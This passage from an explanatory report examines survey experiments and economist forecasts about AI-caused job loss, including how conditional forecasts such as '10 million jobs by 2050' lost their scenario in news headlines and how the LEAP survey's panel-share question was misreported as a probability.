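None of the two-year forecasts has reached its deadline yet. AI users who answered in early 2025 were forecasting up to early 2027, and the March 2026 respondents, whose answers averaged 20%, were forecasting up to March 2028. Hartley and colleagues compare these forecasts with data on job advertisements up to February 2025 and employment up to November 2025, all from before the March 2026 wave. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether workers are misjudging the technology or correctly predicting losses that have not happened yet.

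On the evidence to late 2026, the 20% average looks too high. For it to be right, AI-related job loss would have to become roughly ten times as common as workers now report. The same evidence gives no reason to think that the half of workers who answered below 5% were too optimistic. A rapid change before March 2028 could alter both judgements, and AI has improved a great deal since most of the employment data were collected.

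Even in 2028, a count of lost jobs will not show whose estimates were right. Researchers would have to find the same workers again, check whether those who said 80% lost their jobs more often than those who said 2%, and decide which losses were "due to" AI. They would also miss the effect with the most evidence so far, which is graduates failing to find a first job because firms have stopped hiring juniors. Those graduates have not lost a job, and a survey of workers would not have included them.

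## Experiments that told people how many jobs AI could replace

Hartley and colleagues asked workers for a forecast without giving them a number first. Other researchers have shown a figure or message about automation to a randomly chosen part of a sample, shown the rest something different or nothing, and then asked everyone the same questions. Because the groups are chosen at random, a large enough difference between their answers can be attributed to the message. Researchers ran four such experiments between 2019 and 2024, and most of the changes they found were small.

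### A national figure of 14% or 47%

*Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, reports on a May and June 2024 survey of 4,144 full-time employees in the United States and Japan. One group read that, according to "a well-known study", 14% of current jobs "could be replaced by GenAI in the future". The other group read the same sentence with 47% instead of 14%.

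Neither figure is an estimate of replacement. The 14% is the lowest scenario in a Goldman Sachs report for the share of US employment exposed to automation by AI. The 47% comes from Frey and Osborne, who wrote about computer-controlled equipment nearly a decade before ChatGPT. Aoki and colleagues changed "exposed" to "replaced" because they thought people would interpret "exposed" in different ways. The new wording is easier to understand, but they acknowledge that it may make AI sound worse.

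They gave no time horizon, because the sources gave none, and they did not name the study. Participants estimated what share of jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years, both before and after reading the figure. The question was about society in general, "not about your own work specifically". These were the average answers:

| Country and horizon | Before, both groups | After reading 14% | After reading 47% | Difference between groups |
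|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1 year | 11.1% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 0.7 points |
| Japan, 5 years | 20.8% | 18.5% | 20.1% | 1.6 points |
| Japan, 10 years | 33.6% | 29.6% | 32.7% | 3.1 points |
| US, 1 year | 16.2% | 15.6% | 16.7% | 1.1 points |
| US, 5 years | 24.8% | 23.0% | 25.4% | 2.4 points |
| US, 10 years | 36.4% | 33.7% | 36.9% | 3.2 points |

The two figures were 33 points apart, but they never moved the groups' averages more than about three points apart. Even for the ten-year question, 59% of the Japanese participants and 46% of the Americans gave the same answer as before. For the one-year question, about 10% of participants in Japan and 20% in the US moved their answers away from the figure they had read.

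People may accept an expert figure without changing their answer. A person who expects AI to replace 20% of jobs within ten years can also accept that it could replace 47% "in the future", if the future includes 2060. This might explain why the figures affected the ten-year answers more than the one-year answers. People may also rely more on experts when they feel less sure themselves. In the US, people who lacked confidence in their first ten-year answer moved it by 0.15 points for each extra point between it and the expert figure, while confident people moved theirs by only about 0.05.

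These results also exclude anyone who answered 0% or 100% at any horizon, which removed about 500 people from each Japanese group and 200 from each American one. That was more than a third of the Japanese participants, even though 0% is a reasonable answer to a question about the next 12 months. Aoki and colleagues report that their main results hold with these people included. They also surveyed a third group, who read an unrelated fact about astronomy, but left it out of the analysis, so we can't tell how much answers drift when people answer the same question twice. This matters in Japan, where the group that read 47% ended up slightly below the average starting point at ten years.

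Participants also said how they thought generative AI would affect wages, required skills, productivity and demand for workers in their own job. Expected wages did not change significantly on average in either country. In the US, raising someone's one-year estimate of job replacement by one point lowered their outlook for demand in their own job by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, a marginally significant effect. The figures changed the one-year estimates by only about one point, so the two groups' outlooks differed by roughly four points. The paper's text also reports a 3.0-point fall in required skills, but this is not statistically significant in its own table.

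Among Americans with a degree, both effects were larger and statistically significant, at 8.3 points for demand and 9.1 for skills. But there is reason to doubt them, because they appeared only at one year, where the figures had changed beliefs least, and not at five or ten years. Aoki and colleagues also tested many subgroups, and some would show an effect by chance. In Japan, the clearest difference was in willingness to use generative AI at work, which was 75% among people who read the higher figure and 70% among those who read the lower one.

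### The automatability of one's own occupation

In a German experiment, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, surveyed 3,012 employed adults in May and June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Each participant picked their occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed what percentage of its core tasks a machine could do. A random half then read a study's figure for the percentage of core tasks in their own occupation that "are as of today automatable", and saw the same figure in a chart.

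The percentages came from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, whose experts had judged whether existing technology could fully take over each of an occupation's core tasks. If it could take over 7 of 10, the figure was 70%. Social workers scored 0% and administrative employees 100%.

Compared with these scores, 67.5% of people guessed too low, 21.4% guessed too high, and 11.1% were within five points. Guesses hardly varied with the occupation. The median guess was 20% in occupations where machines could do less than half of the core tasks and 30% in the rest, while the median scores were 25% and 75%. The question's wording may even have hidden part of the underestimation. According to the experiment's registration (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2022, *The substitutability potential of jobs and workers' labor-market expectations*), people were asked what machines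 could do "in the future", while the scores covered only what machines could already do.

After reading the figure, people raised their estimate of how much of their own job a machine could do by an average of 5.1 percentage points, from 26.8%. The estimate rose by 12.9 points in highly automatable occupations and fell by 2.4 in the others. An index of worries about work rose by 0.097 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, that puts the average person who saw the figure at about the 54th percentile of those who did not. In highly automatable occupations the index rose by 0.159 standard deviations, mainly because of two of its five statements, that new technology would replace many of the person's tasks and that their job would no longer exist in a few years.

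Willingness to train also rose, mostly among people in highly automatable occupations:

| Outcome | Average without the figure | Change, everyone | Change, highly automatable occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of taking at least 120 hours of training | 40.7% | +2.3 points | +4.6 points |
| Stated chance of retraining for another occupation within two years | 27.1% | +3.4 points | +5.2 points |
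| Share of wages they would give up during training | 9.6% | +1.3 points | +2.6 points |

Lergetporer and colleagues conclude that the information nearly closed the gap in willingness to train between workers in highly automatable occupations and other workers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the information affected workers in highly automatable occupations. The effects on those workers remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, but the difference between those effects and the effects on other workers does not.

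About 39% of participants accepted an offer of details about training courses and funding, and people who saw the figure were no more likely to accept. When asked which occupation they would retrain for, they did not choose less automatable ones. The figure had covered only their present work, not the occupations they might move to.

### Arrival dates from 2026 to 2060

Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University varied the time horizon, which Aoki and colleagues had not specified. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) describes an experiment with 2,440 US adults. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth saw no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey took place in March 2024 and the texts described experts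 who expected machines to be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses.

Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as retraining and a universal basic income. The dates barely changed their estimates and did not change support for any policy. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, people who had read any date were somewhat more worried about technological unemployment than people who had read none.

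Taken separately, only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. The researchers suggest people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim about the next two years. A simpler possibility is that all three dates had a similar small effect and only one reached significance by chance, which could easily happen with about 600 people in each group. The evidence to mid-2026 favours the people who were unmoved by the earliest date, since the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied show no widespread job loss.

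The university's headline overstates the result. Menon and Zhang found that giving people a date hardly changes how worried they are, which doesn't mean they are unworried. American workers in the 2024–2026 surveys put their chance of losing their job to AI at 20% on average, so many already had some concern before anyone gave them a date.

### A message without a percentage

Melanie Arntz, who had also worked on the 9% estimate of jobs at high risk, tested a reassuring message with two other economists in *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024). In February and March 2019, they surveyed 5,147 people in the US and Germany who had a job or were looking for one. One group read that digital technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because firms that use it can become more competitive and hire more people. The text cited a study of robots in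 17 countries that found no overall fall in hours worked. Another group read that technology shifts employment from unskilled to skilled workers, and a control group read neither.

The reassuring message lowered worry about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, which would put the average reader at about the 44th percentile of worry in the control group. Worry about one's own job fell slightly, but not significantly. The message about skills had little effect, probably because people already believed it. Almost 90% of participants in both countries expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

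Personal worry seems to have stayed the same because people judge the risk to their own job separately from the risk to jobs nationally. In the control group, the correlation between expecting higher national unemployment and worrying about one's own job was less than 0.1. Personal worry was more closely related to what people's jobs were like, such as how routine their tasks were. Distrust seems a weaker explanation, because 87% of the participants who rated the information found it trustworthy.

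On average, the reassuring message had no effect on the policies people wanted, but responses differed depending on whether people had earlier said technology would raise or lower the value of human work. Optimists, who expected it to raise that value, wanted less government help after reading the message. People with neutral views wanted somewhat more, and pessimists did not change. Opposite shifts like these can cancel out. For example, if 30% of people lower their support for a policy by 4 points, 40% raise theirs by 3 points, and the rest do not change, the average stays the same.

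Arntz and colleagues suggest that the groups reacted in opposite ways because good news about jobs can make help seem less necessary, but can also persuade people that the problem is small enough for policy to solve. The opposite reactions need confirmation, because the neutral group's reaction was the weaker of the two and splitting the sample into three left few people in each part. A follow-up survey of Americans four weeks later did not establish whether the effect on worry had lasted.

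Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy, including a control group. They used invented political statements about automation and AI that gave no job-loss figures. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, from 64%, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. People reacted more to the statement that went against their starting beliefs. Similarly, in Arntz and colleagues' experiment, the good news reduced fears of national unemployment among neutral and pessimistic people but not among optimists.

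### Whether an occupational figure has more effect than a national one

The evidence suggests that it does, though none of the four experiments tested the two side by side.

| Experiment | What people read | Effect on beliefs about society | Effect on beliefs about their own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoki and colleagues | 14% or 47% of jobs | Groups about 3 points apart at ten years | Few clear changes |
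| Lergetporer and colleagues | Share of automatable tasks in their occupation | No change in the expected need for training | Automatable share up 5.1 points |
| Menon and Zhang | A date for transformative AI | Little change in expected dates | Little change in expected dates |
| Arntz and colleagues | No overall job losses | Worry down 0.15 standard deviations | No significant change |

The results can be compared by how far people moved towards the figure they read. In the German control group, people's estimates for their own jobs were on average 25.3 points below the expert scores for their occupations. Reading the score cut that difference by 7.0 points, or 28%. In the American and Japanese groups, a 33-point difference between the figures produced a difference of about three points, or 10%, in beliefs about society at ten years. The comparison is rough, because the German question was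 about what machines can already do and the other was about what will happen to jobs.

A national figure *should* affect someone's view of her own job less than a figure for her occupation, because it is less informative about her work.

More recently, Heß and Miano (2026), in *Worker Beliefs about Occupational Mobility*, surveyed 4,506 full-time workers in Germany, starting in November 2024. These workers also had little idea how experts rated their occupations. When experts rated an occupation ten points higher, its workers' own estimates were only about one point higher. Workers did somewhat better with other people's occupations, where the difference was about two points. Heß and Miano suggest that workers may be more objective about jobs that aren't theirs.

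Some of the workers then received information about the risk of displacement by automation and AI, both in their own occupation and in similar ones they could move to. This raised their intention to look for work in another occupation by 0.20 standard deviations, and an effect remained nine months later. Ordinary career advice, in the form of information about wages or training requirements in the other occupations, raised it by only slightly less, 0.15. Unlike in the earlier German experiment, the workers who were told about the risk were also shown alternative occupations. Every participant agreed to let the researchers link the survey to official employment records, so a later study could check who changes occupation.

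### Movement towards a number

These experiments measure how far people's answers move after they read something, but moving towards an expert figure does not necessarily mean learning. Aoki and colleagues gave one group a figure of 14% and the other 47%, and counted people who moved towards either figure as updating their beliefs. If both figures had been forecasts of the same thing, at least one would have been wrong. Neither was a forecast of replacement, so even someone who moved all the way to 47% would not necessarily have had a better idea of what will happen to jobs.

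The German experiment has a similar difficulty. Two office clerks might each think that a machine could do 30% of their work, in an occupation that experts score at 75%. The first is right, because she spends most of her day dealing with visitors. The second does mostly routine paperwork, and her true figure is 75%. Both read the score and raise their estimates to 43%. By the study's measure, both have corrected a misperception, but the first clerk's estimate is now 13 points too high. Lergetporer and colleagues recognise that a job can differ from its occupation's average, but they had no measure of the true figure for each job.

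The scores describe technology as of 2019. In 2022, people in occupations with low scores became slightly less likely to think a machine could do their work. Newer exposure measures rate analytical and managerial work much higher than the older ones did, so some of these people may have been reassured just before language models began to do parts of their jobs. A similar experiment today could give the same people very different scores, and their beliefs might shift towards those as well.

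None of the four experiments asked people for a percentage chance of losing their own job within a stated period, so they did not test for the most important misreading. Someone who learns that machines could do 75% of the core tasks in her occupation might conclude that she has a 75% chance of losing her job, or she might expect to keep it and do different work. The German results show signs of both, since people in highly automatable occupations became more inclined to think that their job would disappear and to expect different tasks.

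People who change their beliefs do not always change their behaviour. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) gave firms of German tax advisers information about automation in four occupations, then compared their answers with records of job advertisements from April to August 2025. The firms did not change their plans to hire and dismiss staff, or their advertising of vacancies. The margin of error for vacancies ran from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50. The firms might still respond over a longer period, because five months is a short time to reorganise an office.

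### New trials and the untested question of format

Two trials registered in 2026 come closer to testing how to present AI job figures, but their registrations include no results. In *AI Survey France* (2026), Aghion and four other researchers planned to survey about 5,000 people in April 2026 and show half of them an infographic about AI's effect on their own occupation. The infographic gives separate scores from 0 to 100 for how far AI can replace workers, make them more productive, and make their tasks easier. It also gives examples of affected tasks and the occupation's rank among all others.

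The French researchers planned to ask people how likely they were to lose their jobs, so the results could show how an exposure score changes a personal forecast. But half the sample would see the infographic and half would not, so the results could not separate the effects of its parts. Any increase in worry among those who saw it might come from the replacement score, the rank or the examples.

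Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people a video about technology replacing workers, a video about technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated one. Half would also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions about the future. This added wording could show whether merely mentioning AI changes people's answers, but the experiment does not vary the format of a job figure.

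No published trial appears to have given people the same AI job figure in two formats and compared what they understood. The medical experiments did this repeatedly with drug risks. An obvious first test would vary the word that Aoki and colleagues changed. One group could read that 47% of jobs are "exposed" to AI, another that AI could "replace" them, and a third could read a version that explains what the researchers measured. All participants would then say what the figure counts and estimate their chance of losing their own job within five years.

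## A forecast of ten million lost jobs that depends on a scenario

Aoki and colleagues told people that generative AI "could" replace 14% or 47% of jobs, but did not say what would have to happen first. A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), collected economists' forecasts for the US economy, first with no assumption about AI and then under three specified scenarios of AI progress. One forecast that made headlines, a loss of about 10 million jobs to AI by 2050, applies only in the fastest scenario, which the economists gave a 14% chance on average.

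### The forecasters and the scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished them. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the team weighted their answers by experience and region. The weighting made the long-term forecasts about work noticeably more extreme, but the change was smaller than the forecasters' uncertainty.

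The scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- Rapid: AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and surpasses all freelance programmers, paralegals and customer service agents.

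In these scenarios, AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is used, so a paralegal might keep her job in the rapid scenario because her firm is slow to adopt it.

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18%. Both estimates for the rapid scenario may already be too low, because AI has improved quickly since February 2026, and even then members of the institute's separate expert panel gave that scenario higher probabilities.

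### Where the 10 million comes from

These are the median economist's forecasts. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Forecast | No condition | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% | About 59% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5% | 6% |
| Yearly economic growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
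| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 | 75% | 80% |

Participation was 62% in February 2026, so the rapid scenario implies a fall of 7 percentage points by 2050. In the slow scenario the median forecast is 59.2%, a fall of 2.8 points, which Karger and colleagues attribute to ageing and other causes besides AI. They attribute the rest of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI:

7 − 2.8 = 4.2 points

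4.2% of 270 million adults ≈ 11 million people

The paper rounds its estimate down to 10 million lost jobs because the method is imprecise. The abstract describes the 4.2 points as "roughly half" of the fall, but they are 60% of it.

The 10 million is therefore the difference in the size of the labour force between two scenarios for 2050. The abstract calls it "lost jobs", but it isn't a count of layoffs. It includes young people who never start work and excludes people who lose a job and look for another, since jobseekers are still in the labour force. Combining the median forecasts for participation and unemployment gives about 12 million fewer people in work in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

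The slow scenario is also an odd stand-in for a world without AI effects. It limits what AI can do only in 2030, so AI could still become extremely capable over the following twenty years. If the economists took that into account, the subtraction removes some of AI's effect along with the effect of ageing.

Both the 55% and the 10 million are conditional on rapid progress. The same subtraction with the unconditional forecast gives 59.2 − 58.3 = 0.9 points, or about 2.4 million people instead of 10 million.

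The size of the forecast loss also depends on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office expects labor force participation of about 62.2% in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The economists' unconditional forecast is 3.9 points lower, which is also about 10 million people. But most of that gap appears even in the slow scenario, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to AI.

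### What happened to the "if" in the news

Compare two sentences:

- If AI progress is rapid, AI will cost about 10 million jobs by 2050.
- AI will cost about 10 million jobs by 2050.

Someone who thinks rapid progress is impossible can accept the sentence with "if" and reject the one without it. Changing "will" to "could" shows readers that the loss is uncertain, but not what condition it depends on or how likely that condition is.

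The headline of HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* uses "could" but omits the scenario the forecast depends on. The article, written for human resources managers, gives that condition in its opening paragraphs and explains the unconditional forecasts at length. The 14% figure appears only near the end, where the writer mistakenly attributes it to the median economist. It was the average, and the median was 10%.

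Semafor's headline and opening sentence also left out the condition. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) began with economists predicting "significant job losses, as AI takes off". Two sentences later, it linked lower participation to "the fastest scenarios" but didn't give the probability of those scenarios.

The New York Times reported the forecast as conditional on rapid AI improvement. Its article, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), said economists consider such improvement "unlikely but plausible". That is a fair description of a 14% probability, but readers could take it to mean anything from 1% to 40%.

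Wilkins's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, in Futurism, was the fullest of the five accounts. It gave the 14%, described the rapid scenario and reported participation forecasts with and without it. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* used the same participation chart as HCAMag under a nearly opposite headline. Both headlines have some basis in the paper, since one draws on the rapid scenario and the other on the unconditional forecasts.

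In these five articles, the condition was missing from the headline more often than from the text, so someone who only sees headlines would get a different forecast from someone who reads on. Five articles are too few to show how often journalists drop conditions.

A report that keeps the "if" also needs to define the scenario, because scenarios with similar names can make very different assumptions. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In its model, the economy then grows by 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The median economist in Karger's study expected growth of only 3.3% a year up to 2030 in the rapid scenario. The figures differ partly because Korinek's scenario specifies how much work AI *does*, while Karger's specifies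 only what AI *can* do.

### One number for several futures

A journalist who wants a single number without an "if" could average over the scenarios. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects AI to cost 10 million jobs if it happens and 1 million if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, applied here to averages, her overall expectation is the loss in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's chance:

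0.20 × 10 million + 0.80 × 1 million = 2.8 million

This average correctly summarizes her beliefs, but she is sure that the number of jobs lost will not be 2.8 million, because she expects either 10 million or 1 million. If a government funds retraining for 2.8 million people, it will have nearly three times as many places as it needs without rapid progress, and fewer than a third of the places it needs with rapid progress. The average is still useful for some purposes, such as setting a fair price for insurance that pays a fixed sum for each lost job.

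Her median forecast is 1 million, because she thinks there is an 80% chance of that outcome. So an editor could truthfully report her forecast as 10 million if progress is rapid, 2.8 million on average, or 1 million at the median. If she raises her estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 40%, the average rises to 4.6 million, even though she still expects the same loss in each scenario.

The unconditional forecasts from Karger and colleagues are medians, so they may barely reflect a scenario with a 14% chance. They also can't be reconstructed from the scenario forecasts. HCAMag's chart gives median forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 of 59.2%, 57.0% and 55.0% in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives 57.6%, not the unconditional median of 58.3%. One person's overall average must equal the probability-weighted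 average across scenarios, but this need not hold for medians taken across many people.

The real forecasts are less sharply divided than the invented ones because each scenario covers a wide range of outcomes. For 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute gives an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation after rapid progress, so the median of 58.3% would be unsurprising even in that scenario. But reporting only the median hides the chance of a much larger drop.

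### Whether a range costs trust

Experts sometimes leave such ranges out because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), using four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

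In their first experiment, some people read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures. Across the topics, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.17 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and made almost no difference to trust in the writers of the report. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers by 0.28, though a second experiment did not confirm the drop in trust in the writers.

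That second experiment also varied the width of the range, and people shown a range twice as wide did not see the number as significantly more uncertain. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without context, participants could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow. This is a problem for forecasts about AI, where the width may be the most important information. A reader might notice that 45.5% to 61% is a range without realizing that the low end means a collapse in paid work and the high end means roughly today's level.

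These experiments were about facts that someone could in principle check today. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested forecasts in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect how people rated its source. In a further study, 2,309 people in the UK read estimates of either current or future COVID-19 deaths, and a range again had little effect. But in an earlier study by another team, people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists. None of these studies tested forecasts of events 25 years away.

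The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) similarly concludes that ranges mostly have neutral or positive effects on credibility. It adds that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones. An expert who wants to be trusted therefore has some incentive to give too narrow a range.

Drawing the range may help people remember it. Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, randomly assigned 1,300 UK residents to versions of a genetic test report. The report said, among other things, that about 2 to 5 out of 8 women with a certain gene variant develop ovarian cancer. Some people saw only text. Others also saw eight figures, with the uncertain ones shaded grey, faded from black to grey, or marked with arrows. The three designs worked about equally well. People who saw pictures remembered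 the size of the risk better than those who saw only text, but the pictures explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

The trial gives little evidence of whether people understood the uncertainty. Recchia and colleagues accepted any single answer within the range, so someone who remembered "3 out of 8" but forgot that there was a range could get full marks. Every version also included the range in its text, so the trial didn't test whether adding one helped or confused people.

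### Uncertain forecasters and forecasters who disagree

A wide range can mean that each expert is unsure, or that the experts are confident and disagree. Here are two invented pairs of economists forecasting participation in 2050:

| Pair | Best guesses | Each one's standard deviation | Average of their own variances | Variance of their best guesses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 53% and 57% | 5 points | 25 | 4 | 29 |
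| Divided | 50% and 60% | 2 points | 4 | 25 | 29 |

Both pairs have an average forecast of 55% and a total variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 29, so a summary that gave only those numbers would make them look identical. But the unsure pair largely agree that nobody knows, while at least one economist in the divided pair is probably badly wrong.

The 45.5% to 61% range shows how uncertain a typical economist was. Karger and colleagues took the median of the economists' low estimates and the median of their high ones, so disagreement between economists does not widen the range. When they pooled everyone's forecasts, which includes that disagreement, the range for the rapid scenario grew to about 45% to 65%.

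Their variance decomposition measures uncertainty and disagreement separately, and divides each according to whether it concerns the pace of AI or what happens to the economy at a given pace. For the economists' forecasts of participation, the shares are:

| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
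| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In their abstract, Karger and colleagues attribute expert disagreement mainly to different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, based on a comparison of 39.7% with 0.2%. But more than half of the variance in the 2050 forecasts comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, not from disagreement between them.

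The 0.2% probably understates how much disagreement about AI matters. Karger and colleagues asked for low and high estimates only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, they disagree about AI, but the calculation counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about the economy. Such differences were common, with a quarter of the economists giving slow progress a chance of about 17% or less and another quarter giving it 60% or more.

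## Shares of experts reported as chances of an event

In the summer of 2025, before it surveyed economists, the Forecasting Research Institute put much the same three scenarios to another group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. That November, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, although the institute had not asked anyone for that chance.

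### What the institute asked

The panel's 339 experts were computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. On average, the experts predicted that 28% of the panel would choose "slow" and 23% "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The superforecasters predicted 14% for "rapid", and the public predicted 26%.

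The main text, a footnote and the questionnaire described the question in three different ways, as the pseudonymous critic titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out. The difference is easy to see with an expert who is certain that the vote will split exactly 28–49–23:

| Where the wording appeared | What it refers to | Her answer for "rapid" |
|---|---|---|
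| Main text | The chance that "rapid" is the best match | Any number, depending on whether she agrees with the panel |
| Footnote | The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" | 0%, because "moderate" will win |
| Questionnaire | The percentage of the panel that chooses "rapid" | 23% |

The institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum also left out "best match". It reported a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer.

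titotal credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with spotting the mistake. After discussions with both critics, the institute had reworded the report and the announcement by 2 December 2025. They now said that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will call progress rapid.

The new sentence matches the question, but readers could still misunderstand it. The same report says that 23% of experts predict near-perfect AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. That 23% is the share of experts who made that forecast in 2025. Someone who reads both sentences could easily conclude that 23% of experts expect rapid progress, which the survey did not measure either.

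### Why the conversion fails

Bouchard imagined two people who both think that 30% of the panel will choose "slow". One is 51% sure of this and the other is 99% sure, but both answer 30%. This assumes that each gives the share she thinks most likely, or that the other shares she considers possible balance out above and below 30%. Their answers don't show how confident they are, or how likely they think slow progress is.

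A forecaster can also be unsure how AI will progress but sure how the panel would judge each outcome. Suppose she sees a 51% chance of a leap so clear that the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance of no progress, in which case nobody will. She will answer 100% if she reports the most likely share of the panel choosing "rapid", but 51% if she reports the average share.

According to titotal, the institute scores this question by squared error, the square of the gap between the answer and the result. This rule favours a forecaster who answers with the average result she expects. Her expected penalty is about 2,500 if she answers 51% and 4,900 if she answers 100%. So if she knows the rule, she should answer 51%, which in this case equals her probability of rapid progress.

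It does so because she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. In general, the best answer under this rule is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the chance of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* is the share that will choose it anyway if it doesn't.

In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 to choose it if it doesn't:

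0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 people, or 37% of the panel

The post gives 20 people, or 35%, which is slightly too low. The error is harmless, but the example supports a stronger conclusion than the post draws. Two people could both answer 23% even if one thought rapid progress was impossible and the other gave it a 46% chance. The first would share this forecaster's view of the panel and so expect 13 votes. The second would expect half the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and nobody to choose it otherwise.

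The share and the chance can also match by luck. If *p* is 20%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 5%, the formula gives a share of 20%, because the panellists who wrongly reject "rapid" in one future offset those who wrongly choose it in the other.

All this assumes that the experts answered the question as written, and some probably didn't. The question ran to more than three pages, with three long scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said on the forum that he had misread it. Panellists' written explanations also suggest that they interpreted it differently. One gave a roughly 35% chance that AI could automate all remote work by the end of 2030, which is a probability about AI. Another expected rapid progress in most areas but thought that public perception would stay divided, which is closer to a prediction about votes.

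If most panellists misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original sentence was closer to what they meant than the corrected one. The answers don't show how many did. In a later wave, the institute dropped a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways, but it kept this one.

### The case for asking about the panel

The institute asked such a roundabout question because it pays prizes for accurate forecasts. Experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but their votes can be counted. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, told titotal that the question also separates a forecaster's own opinion from the panel's. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction of what his colleagues will say.

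Research on forecasting gives this approach some support. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers evaluates them almost as well as scoring them against real outcomes. But this is evidence about who forecasts well, and it does not make a predicted share of votes equal to the chance of an event.

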